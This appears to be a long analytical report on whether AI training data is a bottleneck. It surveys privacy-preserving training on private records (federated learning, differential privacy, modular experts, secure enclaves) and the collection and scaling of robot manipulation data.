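These results suggest that the relevance of data matters much more than its volume. Tens of thousands of well-chosen prompts changed how useful GPT-3 was, while 400 trillion tokens of private text might add as much as ten months of growth in compute. If so, a forecaster can learn almost nothing from the zettabyte figure, and a few good archives or expert-written tasks could matter more than all the email in Gmail.

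But sometimes relevant data is so scarce that only more of it would help. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about four of the New York patients. A model would need records from a hundred such hospital systems to learn from 400 cases. Trask and Strahm's argument is strongest here, because the records exist but their owners won't pool them. They propose attribution-based control, which would let each owner decide which of a model's predictions its data may support.

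Similarly, an office agent that practises only on Spirit's archive may learn where Spirit kept its files instead of how to find files in an unfamiliar company. The number of different companies, patients and tasks is therefore a better measure of private data than bytes or tokens. By that measure, the archive trade is still small. SimpleClosure's 150 or so deals come from startups, which can supply plenty of examples of people fixing software but probably very few of hospitals scheduling operations or insurers settling claims.

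## How private data can be used without handing it over

A hospital that won't give its records to an AI developer might still let a model learn from them on the hospital's own computers. It might also share them if nobody could recover a patient's details from the finished model. Keeping the records in place and keeping them out of the model's answers are separate problems, and most methods solve only one.

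### Federated learning

Federated learning sends the model to the data. A central server gives each site a copy of the model's parameters, also called weights. Each site trains its copy on its own records and returns the changed weights. The server averages them into a new model and repeats the cycle.

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at three US nuclear weapons laboratories. The labs tested it by further training Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on scientific papers too new to be in the models' original training data. Each lab held a third of the papers. Because the papers were public, this tested the software rather than the value of private data. The labs have since used the system to train models on their own proprietary data.

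A separate project fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 across four supercomputers, each holding different kinds of chemistry problems. The shared model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds of averaging, and it consistently beat models trained at single sites. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) also found that federated fine-tuning came close to training on pooled data, using a platform from the vendor Sherpa.ai. *Photon* (2024) reports using federated training to build models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with lower error than centralised training. Flower Labs, which develops federated learning software, funded the computing for that work, so independent replication would be useful.

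How much a site gains depends on how much data it already has. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) found the clearest benefit for hospitals that had just joined or had few records. A hospital's own model became competitive after about 3,000 training examples. At hospitals with large datasets, even a model trained on everyone's pooled records was only slightly better than a strong local one. Connecting more institutions therefore won't always improve a model much, though these average results could hide gains on rare diseases.

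Federated training is also awkward to run. In the usual version, every site has to wait for the slowest one, and jobs on shared supercomputers can spend longer queueing than training. A copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which strained the machines that did the averaging. Each site also has to trust somebody else's code with its most sensitive data. Kotevska and colleagues found that in regulated fields, contracts and approvals often determine how fast the work moves.

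The returned weights can still reveal the records. Many language models store a separate row of numbers for each token, and a training step on one message changes only the rows for tokens in that message. Anyone who sees that update can tell which words the message contained, though not their order. In more elaborate attacks, an attacker searches for text that would have produced the update, or tests whether a particular record was in the training data.

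Sites can hide their individual updates with secure aggregation. Each pair of sites agrees on a random number, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel out when the server adds up all the updates, so the server can recover only the total. But the server uses that total to update a model, which can still memorise and repeat its training text.

### Differential privacy

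Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person from the finished model. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training procedure A, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set O of possible results. Adding or removing one person can therefore make any result at most e^ε times more likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. Smaller values of ε give more privacy.

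Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training data. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, examining the model could justify raising that estimate to at most 88%. With ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no protection, although real attacks usually fall far short of the limit.

Ordinary training averages the gradients (the changes to the weights that would reduce the error) of a batch of examples. To keep the examples private, the program first computes a separate gradient for each one. It then shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, a step called clipping, which limits how much any one example can affect the average. Finally, it averages the clipped gradients and adds enough random noise to hide whether any one example was included.

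*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that the separate gradients take more memory and time. The noise is a bigger problem. A developer can reduce its effect by averaging over very large batches, but that uses compute that could have gone into a bigger model. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters under 18 levels of noise, and found that the best model for a budget of 10²² FLOP has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

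Extra compute also stops helping much sooner. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, their scaling law levels off at around 10²⁰ FLOP and a model of 114 million parameters. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, even with a looser privacy guarantee of ε ≈ 10. The limit depends on the number of people, not on how much each one writes, and there are only about eight billion people. If the law holds for larger models, nobody could train a frontier model from scratch while protecting each person in this way. This conclusion extrapolates far beyond the small models tested, and better methods could change it.

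### What VaultGemma cost

Google scaled private training to a billion parameters by protecting pieces of text instead of people. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model trained from scratch with ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's 13 trillion tokens of training text contain almost 13 billion such sequences, far more than the number of people in any dataset.

Each training step averaged about 518,000 sequences, and there were 100,000 steps. VaultGemma therefore processed about 53 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about as much compute as GPT-3, a model with 175 times as many parameters. Google used only 2 trillion tokens for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, which still did much better:

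| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare VaultGemma's quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. The comparison seems fair, though VaultGemma scored well below even GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

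Google tested the privacy protection by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued them correctly. It found no memorised passages, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some. But the privacy guarantee covers only one sequence at a time. If ten sequences describe the same patient, the guarantee for that patient weakens to about ε = 20, which guarantees almost no privacy. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where developers know which data belongs to which user.

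Many records belong to several people. An email, for example, has a sender and at least one recipient, and it may discuss someone else. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, Mckenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by selecting a subset of the data in which each person appears only a limited number of times. A simple greedy method did about as well as more elaborate ones in most of the paper's tests.

The limit can force a developer to discard most of the data. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees has an archive of 100 million internal emails, and the developer allows each employee to appear in up to 100 of them. Since every email involves at least two people, the developer can keep at most 500,000 emails, or half a percent of the archive. A higher limit would keep more emails but require more noise.

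### Private fine-tuning

Another option, which takes less computing power, is to pretrain on public text and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on private records. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model learns new facts this way. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its pretraining data. They then had it write articles on some of the same topics and checked each claim against the original article.

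On topics in AI, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with differential privacy, 33.8% were correct at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model had learned few or no new facts. On science topics, where the model already knew more, private fine-tuning kept a little over a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

The privately trained models often did better than the ordinary one on the usual measure of error, which is how well a model predicts text, but they got more facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times in the training data before a privately trained model learned it. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to learning habits that many people share, such as how they phrase requests, than to learning from a handful of patients with a rare disease.

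Adding noise during training can protect more than necessary. The privacy guarantee holds even against someone who has the model's weights, but most users of a commercial model see only its answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* therefore looks at adding noise when the model generates text instead.

### Separately trained modules

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each data owner train its own part of a model. The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI, started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text. Each owner would take a copy, add an expert (a second version of the layers that hold most of the model's parameters), and train the expert on its private data while the public parts stay frozen. The owner would also train a short list of numbers that helps determine which tokens the expert handles in the finished model.

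The developer then combines the experts into a mixture-of-experts model without seeing anyone's data. The experts work reasonably well together because each was trained alongside the same frozen public model.

Shi and colleagues tried this with seven stand-ins for private data, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The finished model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion at a time. Its average score was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In a smaller test with three of the datasets, the score rose from 36.9 to 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data with twice the compute scored 51.5 in that test, so the separate experts achieved about three quarters of its gain.

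Much of the improvement was in mathematics and code, which the public model could barely do. Frontier models already train on plenty of both. The experiment is good evidence that modules can capture most of the value of data that owners withhold, but weak evidence of how valuable real private data would be.

A data owner can withdraw its data by having its expert removed from the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks hardly changed. Ordinary training has no comparable way to undo the effect of one dataset.

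Handing over an expert still carries some risk of exposing its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many the models could reproduce almost exactly. A model trained directly on the documents reproduced 1.6%, the combined model 0.7%, and a model that had never seen them 0.1%. An owner might accept that risk for textbooks but not for medical notes. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which would bring back the drawbacks it had for VaultGemma, at least for that expert.

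The method also becomes unwieldy when many owners take part. Each expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters, so a thousand hospitals would add more than 4 trillion. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces FlexOlmo's experts with compressed versions that need a third of the memory and perform as well or better on most tests. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion tokens, more than the estimated size of the Spirit Airlines archive. *DistMoE* (2026) reports that experts trained this way can still diverge.

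Developers want workplace archives mainly for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, works badly in post-training. Their version gradually unfreezes those layers and averages them afterwards. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, it scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for retraining one model on everything. But the step that teaches the model when to use each expert needs a 5% sample of the fine-tuning data from every field, so owners of private data would have to share some examples or find public substitutes.

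### Attribution-based control

Data owners in FlexOlmo can only join or leave. Attribution-based control, which Trask and Strahm propose, would also let them allow some uses of their data and refuse others. Users could choose which sources contribute to the answers they get.

A hospital might let its records help doctors but not insurers. When a doctor asked a question, the system would check every owner's rules, run only the parts of the model that came from sources the doctor had chosen and whose owners permitted the use, and combine the results. It could also pay the owners whose data contributed.

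Trask founded OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private computing. OpenMined's *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* explains that training an ordinary model adds the effects of all the examples together in the same weights. The separate contributions can't be recovered from the total, just as 7 could be 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. OpenMined proposes keeping widely shared knowledge, such as grammar, in common weights and storing each source's particular knowledge separately. Differential privacy could separate the two, since it filters out whatever only a few sources contain.

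Parts of this approach already exist. RETRO and ATLAS are language models that look up passages in an outside database. According to Trask and Strahm, they match GPT-3's performance with 25 to 50 times fewer parameters. A data owner could withdraw its passages from such a database at any time. FlexOlmo offers similar control over knowledge stored in a model's weights, because its experts can be removed.

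Trask and Strahm believe that the components are ready and only need assembling, but OpenMined's paper lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, that the source-specific knowledge can be divided by owner, and that the pieces will work well together. FlexOlmo supports the last two with eight sources, far fewer than the thousands of owners in the proposal.

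Enforcing the rules would be difficult too. The system would have to distinguish a doctor's question from an insurer's, and an insurer could pose as a doctor. A user could also collect enough answers to train another model, and the data's original owners would have no control over it.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the person running the computer can't look into. Before sending any data, a hospital gets a statement, signed by the chip, identifying the program it is running. If that is the agreed program, the hospital sends its records in encrypted form, along with a key that only the enclave can use. The chip decrypts the records inside the enclave, trains the model there, and releases only what both sides agreed on, such as the finished weights.

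Nvidia's H100 chips support secure enclaves, so a small clinic could rent a protected machine instead of buying its own cluster. But the clinic has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. Researchers have extracted secrets from several earlier processor enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing. An enclave also can't stop the finished model from repeating what it memorised.

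Trask and Strahm compare the slowdown from privacy technologies to that of ordinary web encryption. This is plausible for enclaves, where the chip still does normal arithmetic on decrypted data, but not for homomorphic encryption, which they also recommend. Homomorphic encryption computes on data without decrypting it, and is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

### When permission is the obstacle

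These methods help most when a law or contract restricts where data can go. Federated learning can satisfy a rule that records must stay in the hospital or the country, but it can't make up for missing consent. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, training on personal data counts as using the data, wherever the training happens. A hospital that collected records to treat patients would still need a legal basis for using them to train a commercial model.

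Some data licences expire or forbid commercial use. If the developer trains a removable module on such data, they can delete it when the licence ends or leave it out of a commercial product. A federated model averages everyone's contributions together, so removing one would require retraining.

Differential privacy limits how much a model depends on each protected piece of text, but it doesn't settle a copyright claim, because an author may object to any use of a book in training. VaultGemma's guarantee also wouldn't cover a whole book, since it applies to each sequence separately and a 100,000-word novel fills about 130 sequences.

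### What has worked at what size

The table lists the largest demonstrations described here. It leaves out enclaves because they can protect any of these methods, and attribution-based control because no complete system exists.

| Method | Model size | Data used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated further pretraining | 70 billion | Public papers at three labs | The system ran across all three |
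| Federated fine-tuning | 7 billion | Public chemistry data at four sites | Better than any single site's model |
| Private pretraining | 1 billion | Google's usual training text | Roughly GPT-2's level |
| Private fine-tuning | 6 billion | Wikipedia | Most or all of the gain in new facts lost |
| Separate modules | 37 billion | Stand-ins for private data | About three quarters of the gain from pooling, in a smaller test |

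Even the largest of these models is less than a twentieth of the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and none of these tests measured what truly private data would add. Federated learning and separate modules look the most likely to scale, because neither requires much extra training compute. Differentially private pretraining looks the least likely. All the world's private text might help a developer with a hundredfold larger budget about as much as a fourfold increase in compute. VaultGemma used about 27 times as many training tokens as Gemma 3 1B and was still much worse, so with a penalty that large, a developer would lose more from the privacy protection than it gained from the text.

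## Robot data: how it is made and what more of it buys

Most of the data that robots need has to be made, whereas private records already exist and the difficulty is getting permission to use them. Developers have recently found cheaper ways to make robot data, and the largest collections have grown about a hundredfold in two years. That is a step-change, but its benefits may be limited to robots.

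### Why nobody can scrape it

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs robot movements. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains that each training example pairs the camera images and joint positions at one moment with what the robot did next. The model predicts the next movements, often as joint angles, and training adjusts it to bring its predictions closer to the recorded movements.

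Most developers start with a vision-language model trained on web text and images, then add a second network that produces the robot's movements. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a model built this way that plans 50 small movements at a time.

Web text includes the next word that a language model is trained to predict, but web video doesn't include the motor commands that a robot must learn to produce. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry. However, software can't yet recover exact finger movements from a flat image. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) points out that video also leaves out touch and the forces at each joint.

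### Five ways to make it

The traditional method is remote control, or teleoperation. A person moves the controls, the robot copies the movement, and a computer records everything. The data fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of robot time. Operators also move slowly, partly because they can't feel what the robot is touching. China is still expanding this approach. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that the country had opened more than 70 robot training grounds by the end of June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction.

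Wu and colleagues trained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of remote-control data from nine kinds of robot. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes its successor, trained on 50,000 hours of robot recordings and 10,000 hours of human video.

A cheaper method collects data without a robot. A worker does the task with a handheld gripper that resembles the robot's and has a camera attached. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used this method to collect over 100,000 hours of data in homes, offices, factories and outdoor spaces. A vision-language model then labelled the whole collection in about two weeks by describing what changed in each short clip. Because a robot arm doesn't move like a human one, Xiaomi added about 10,000 hours of training data, most of it from real robots.

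First-person video is simpler still, since people can wear a camera and use their own hands. The difficulty is turning human movements into robot movements. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used software to locate 21 points on each hand in the video, then calculated the joint angles that would put a 22-joint robot hand in a similar pose. When they trained a model only on wrist movements, without these joint angles, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

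Until recently, little suitable video existed. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recorded 829 hours using Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every finger joint. *OpenEgo* (Jawaid and Xiang, 2025) combined six public datasets and still had only 1,107 hours. According to O'Shei, Nvidia released 100,000 hours with head and hand tracking in November 2026, from an internal collection of one million hours.

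Simulation can produce as much data as a developer's compute allows. It works well for robots that walk or fly, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass, and friction depends on tiny features of each surface. High scores in simulation also may not carry over to real tasks. Wu and colleagues report that LingBot-VLA succeeded in 89% of attempts on a set of simulated tasks but only 17% on a set of real ones, though the tasks were different, so simulation doesn't explain the whole gap.

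Building good simulations has become easier. Einsia AI (2026) announced 10,807 simulated tasks that AI coding agents had built from videos of real robots. Its system rejects any environment in which objects pass through each other, because a model could learn to exploit the flaw.

Finally, a developer can train a world model, a neural network that predicts what a camera will see next. World models can learn from ordinary video with no record of the actions. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that one such model, Orca, learned from 125,000 hours of video and matched π0.5, a well-known model from Physical Intelligence, on five tasks. Nvidia hopes to make up for the shortage of data by using compute to generate synthetic data. If that worked, a step-change in computing power would also cause one in robot data.

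| Method | Cost per hour | Realism | Large example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | High: a robot and an operator | Exact for that robot | About 20,000 hours (LingBot-VLA) |
| Handheld grippers | Moderate: a worker and a device | Real objects, but no robot arm | Over 100,000 hours (Xiaomi) |
| First-person video | Low: a worker and a camera | Real objects, but human hands | 1 million hours (Nvidia) |
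| Simulation | Mostly compute, once built | Poor for contact and friction | 10,807 tasks (Einsia AI) |
| World models | Low: existing video and compute | Depends on what the model has learned | 125,000 hours (Orca) |

Robots that already do useful work are another source of data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. These data are completely realistic and cost almost nothing to collect, but they cover a narrow range of tasks.

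### What the scaling studies found

Developers have run several experiments to measure how much adding data helps. In all four described here, the company that built the model led the team.

Zheng and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, trained the same kind of model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. They then tested how well each version predicted hand movements in videos it hadn't seen. The error fit this formula almost perfectly:

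L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as hours of video, but that can't be right, because the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002.

This trend can't continue forever, since the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours. The constants are rounded, so that figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 18 million. Nvidia's million-hour collection may be large enough to show where the gains start to shrink.

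For the real-robot tests, the team gave each model up to 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or moving liquid with a syringe. The average task-completion score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the amount of video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. A small amount of matched data made the video more useful. After the team added 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks, a robot learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88.

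Xiaomi tested its model in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. The company didn't have enough compute to repeat the experiment with all 100,000 hours, so it used up to about 20,000. Without any of this data, the model succeeded in 26% of attempts at four household tasks. With 2,500 hours it succeeded in 53%, with 10,000 in 69%, and with 20,000 in 75%.

Xiaomi's results support The Decoder's conclusion that more data helps much more than a bigger model when measured by prediction error, but less clearly when measured by success on real robots. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Going from 2.6 billion to 5.1 billion parameters raised it by 14 points, and doubling the model again raised it by 4.

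Xiaomi used the full 100,000 hours to train the model it entered in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark. The model scored 57.4% (57.6% in the paper's introduction), compared with 46.6% for the previous leader. The two models scored about the same on simple actions (80% and 79%), but on unfamiliar combinations of actions Xiaomi's model scored 32% and the previous leader scored 8%. This is encouraging for generalisation, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to the extra data alone.

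The company Generalist works at a larger scale. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes models trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist trained models on different amounts of this data, then trained each of them further on 16 sets of tasks. Prediction error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

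Here D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same fraction, whereas in Nvidia's formula it subtracts a fixed amount. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 billion and 7 billion kept learning.

Generalist also checked the results on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. More data led to higher success rates. In April 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1* reported results for a new model trained on over 500,000 hours of data. Its three published comparisons covered servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. On average, models with no pretraining succeeded in 19% of attempts, GEN-0 in 64%, and GEN-1 in 99%, with about an hour of robot data for each task.

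That is a capability jump on those tasks, but the data less than doubled, and an increase that small is unlikely to explain it. GEN-1 also used more compute, better training methods, and reinforcement learning. Generalist says other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%.

The broadest test also produced the weakest results. Wu and colleagues found that LingBot-VLA's success rate kept rising as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. But when they tested the finished model on 100 tasks with four kinds of robot, it succeeded in only 17% of attempts, even after 130 demonstrations of each task. The three rival models did worse, including π0.5 at 13%.

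| Model | Hours of pretraining data | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 1,000 → 20,000 | Completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 on five tasks |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 0 → 2,500 → 20,000 | Success rose from 26% to 53% to 75% on four tasks |
| GEN-0 and GEN-1 | 0 → 270,000 → over 500,000 | Success rose from 19% to 64% to 99% on three tasks, with other changes |
| LingBot-VLA | 3,000 → 20,000 | Success rose on 25 tasks; the final model averaged 17% on 100 |

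In all four cases, more data improved performance on real robots. The fall in prediction error didn't guarantee this. Prediction error is measured on recordings, which continue correctly whatever the model predicts, but a real robot's small mistake moves the object, and the robot then faces a situation that may not appear in its training data. Success rates are therefore much better evidence than prediction error, though the wide range of results shows that they depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

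Outside researchers have found a similar pattern in smaller experiments. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers and found that performance generally improved with more resources, and faster than in language tasks. In one study it cites, performance improved with the number of objects and environments in the data, with exponents between −0.446 and −0.844. If these exponents describe the shortfall from perfect performance, ten times more variety would remove 64% to 86% of it. The corresponding exponent for text is −0.076, so ten times more data reduces loss by only 16%. But loss and task performance are different measures, and early robots had plenty of room for easy gains. Only 13% of the papers tested scaling, and only one varied compute.

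### Hours, steps and the 100,000-year gap

Robot data come in hours and text comes in tokens, so comparing them requires a conversion. Nvidia's videos have 30 frames a second, and each frame can supply one action step. A million hours is therefore

1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 30 steps ≈ 108 billion steps

The largest known collection of human movement data is about a third the size of the training set for GPT-3, a 2020 language model that learned from about 300 billion tokens. It is about one three-hundredth the size of V4-Pro's training set.

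A step isn't quite like a token, though. Each step takes 56 numbers to describe two wrists and two 22-joint hands, so a million hours contains about 6 trillion numbers. But a hand barely moves in the thirtieth of a second between steps, so most of those numbers are nearly the same as the previous ones. Counting whole tasks avoids this problem. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours contain 2.4 million recordings, so a million hours at that rate would contain about 24 million. V4-Pro's training text would fill about 19 billion average web pages. If one recorded task counts as one page, the million-hour robot collection is about 800 times smaller.

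In the best-known comparison, from August 2025, Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings. He argued that, at that rate, developers would need 100,000 years to collect a comparable amount of data to train a general-purpose robot.

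His estimate of the reading time is reasonable. Someone reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would get through about 17 trillion tokens in 100,000 years, which is a typical size for a recent training set. But the estimate of robot data soon went out of date:

| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| π0, 2024 | Over 10,000 | 1.1 |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0, robot recordings only | 50,000 | 6 |
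| GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia's internal collection, November 2026 | 1 million | 114 |

The gap has shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 900-fold if human video counts, but it is still about 17,000-fold if only recordings from real robots count, as in Goldberg's original comparison. Goldberg repeated the argument in an interview published in January 2026, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026). He still thinks there is little high-quality data on how robots interact with the real world.

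More million-hour collections are planned. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) reports that Riemann, a Chinese robotics company, wants to collect a million hours by the end of 2026. It had already used 232,000 hours to train its first model. The article cites an estimate that only about 500,000 hours of high-quality data exist worldwide. Generalist and Nvidia each claim at least that much, so the estimate must be too low or exclude much of what they have collected.

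A thousandfold increase would take a long time at today's pace. Generalist said in November 2025 that it was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week, and its total five months later fits that rate. At 10,000 hours a week, it would need almost 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. If the largest collection doubled every year instead, it would reach that size in about ten years.

Cost alone might not prevent this. At an assumed $20 an hour for wages and equipment, 100,000 years of human recordings would cost about $17.5 billion and take about 440,000 full-time workers a year. That is a lot for a robotics company but a small part of what the AI industry spends on data centres. Collecting the data by remote control would also require hundreds of thousands of robots. China, which supplies about 80% of the world's humanoid robot exports, exported only 14,400 in 2025, according to 24 Chasa.

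Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. Xiaomi's results offer one rough way to check. As the data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, each doubling removed about 19% of the remaining failures. If that trend continued, a million hours would raise the success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 75% to about 92%. Reaching 99% would take around 800 million hours, or about 90,000 years.

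The close match with Goldberg's figure is a coincidence. The results come from only four tasks, and if the last success rate had been 80% instead of 75%, the answer would have been nearly 30 times smaller. Still, the calculation shows why pretraining data alone may be a slow route to reliable robots. GEN-1 reached 99% much sooner, but under easier conditions, because each robot practised the task it would later perform.

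### Is data still the limit?

Robot data are easier to get than before, but they still limit how good the models are. Generalist announced in November 2025 that robotics is "no longer limited by data". That is a fair description of how collection has changed, because a company that can ship thousands of cheap devices to workplaces no longer has to wait for robots. But Generalist's own scaling law predicts that its models would keep improving with more data, and the company has kept collecting.

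Xiaomi reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the main bottleneck was the amount of data. It found signs that its models were already big enough for 20,000 hours of data.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating all hours of data as equal. Generalist compared data from different suppliers and found that quality and variety mattered more than volume. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar result, in which more demonstrations soon stopped helping but new objects and places continued to help. A million hours from a thousand factories could be less useful than 100,000 hours from a wider range of places.

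A model's success rate also depends on the type of robot it controls. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 14% of attempts on the Galaxea R1Pro but only 3% to 6% on the other three robots. They attribute the difference to the large amount of R1Pro data in the model's pretraining. A developer may therefore need new data when switching to a different robot, which isn't a problem for text.

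Better methods can make up for some missing data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a model whose robot pretraining used only single-arm data. After further training, it succeeded in 72% of attempts at two-armed tasks such as folding towels, compared with 44% for a similar model without that pretraining.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disputes how soon. He wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can then collect data while they work. He has a financial interest in this strategy because Ambi follows it, but Ambi's 22 years of data are evidence that it works in at least one industry. Roboticists disagree about whether to rely on more data or on conventional engineering, and researchers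 from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich have published a summary of the debate, according to The Robot Report.

It is also getting harder to tell whether a robot has learned a general skill. The Decoder reports that critics accused Physical Intelligence of overstating how well its model π0.7 could generalise, because the model may have been recalling similar examples from its training data. Outsiders can't easily check whether a test is new to a model trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of private data. Wu and colleagues checked this for their own test and found that about half of its basic actions weren't among the 100 most common in the training data.

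### Robot skill or general ability?

So far, knowledge has moved mainly from language models to robots. A robot that has never handled a toy dinosaur can still pick one up on request if its model learned from the web what dinosaurs look like. Google DeepMind demonstrated this in 2023 with RT-2, a vision-language model that it trained further on robot data. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts, while an earlier robot model that lacked the same web training succeeded in 32%.

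General knowledge doesn't supply the movements, though. The vision-language model that Einsia AI used succeeded in 0.8% of its simulated tasks before training on about 17,000 recorded attempts, and 21.2% afterward. Language training may also not be essential for simple jobs, since Generalist says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical data.

There is much less evidence that robot data improve language or reasoning, and some evidence that they can do harm. When Xiaomi trained its model on movements, it made a tenth of the training examples ordinary image-and-text data to preserve what the model already knew. Google saw the same risk in PaLM-E, a 2023 model that learned from text, images and robot tasks together. The smallest version lost 87% of its performance on tests of generating language. The largest, with 562 billion parameters, forgot much less but still lost 4%.

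Generalist expects more, arguing that machines can only make sense of the knowledge in Wikipedia by experiencing the physical world. This is a version of what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more words. On this view, a language model can describe how a glass breaks without understanding what breaking is.

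There are good reasons to doubt that physical experience is necessary. People who are blind from birth learn a great deal about colour from conversation, including which colours sighted people consider similar. RT-2 shows that knowledge from text and images can help a machine act correctly on real objects, which would be surprising if that knowledge were meaningless. Language models have also improved rapidly at mathematics and programming without controlling a robot.

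Generalist itself cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than abstract reasoning, although they are easier for people. If reasoning can develop before physical skill, it probably doesn't depend on that skill. Physical grounding could still matter for some tasks, such as predicting whether a stack of boxes will fall.

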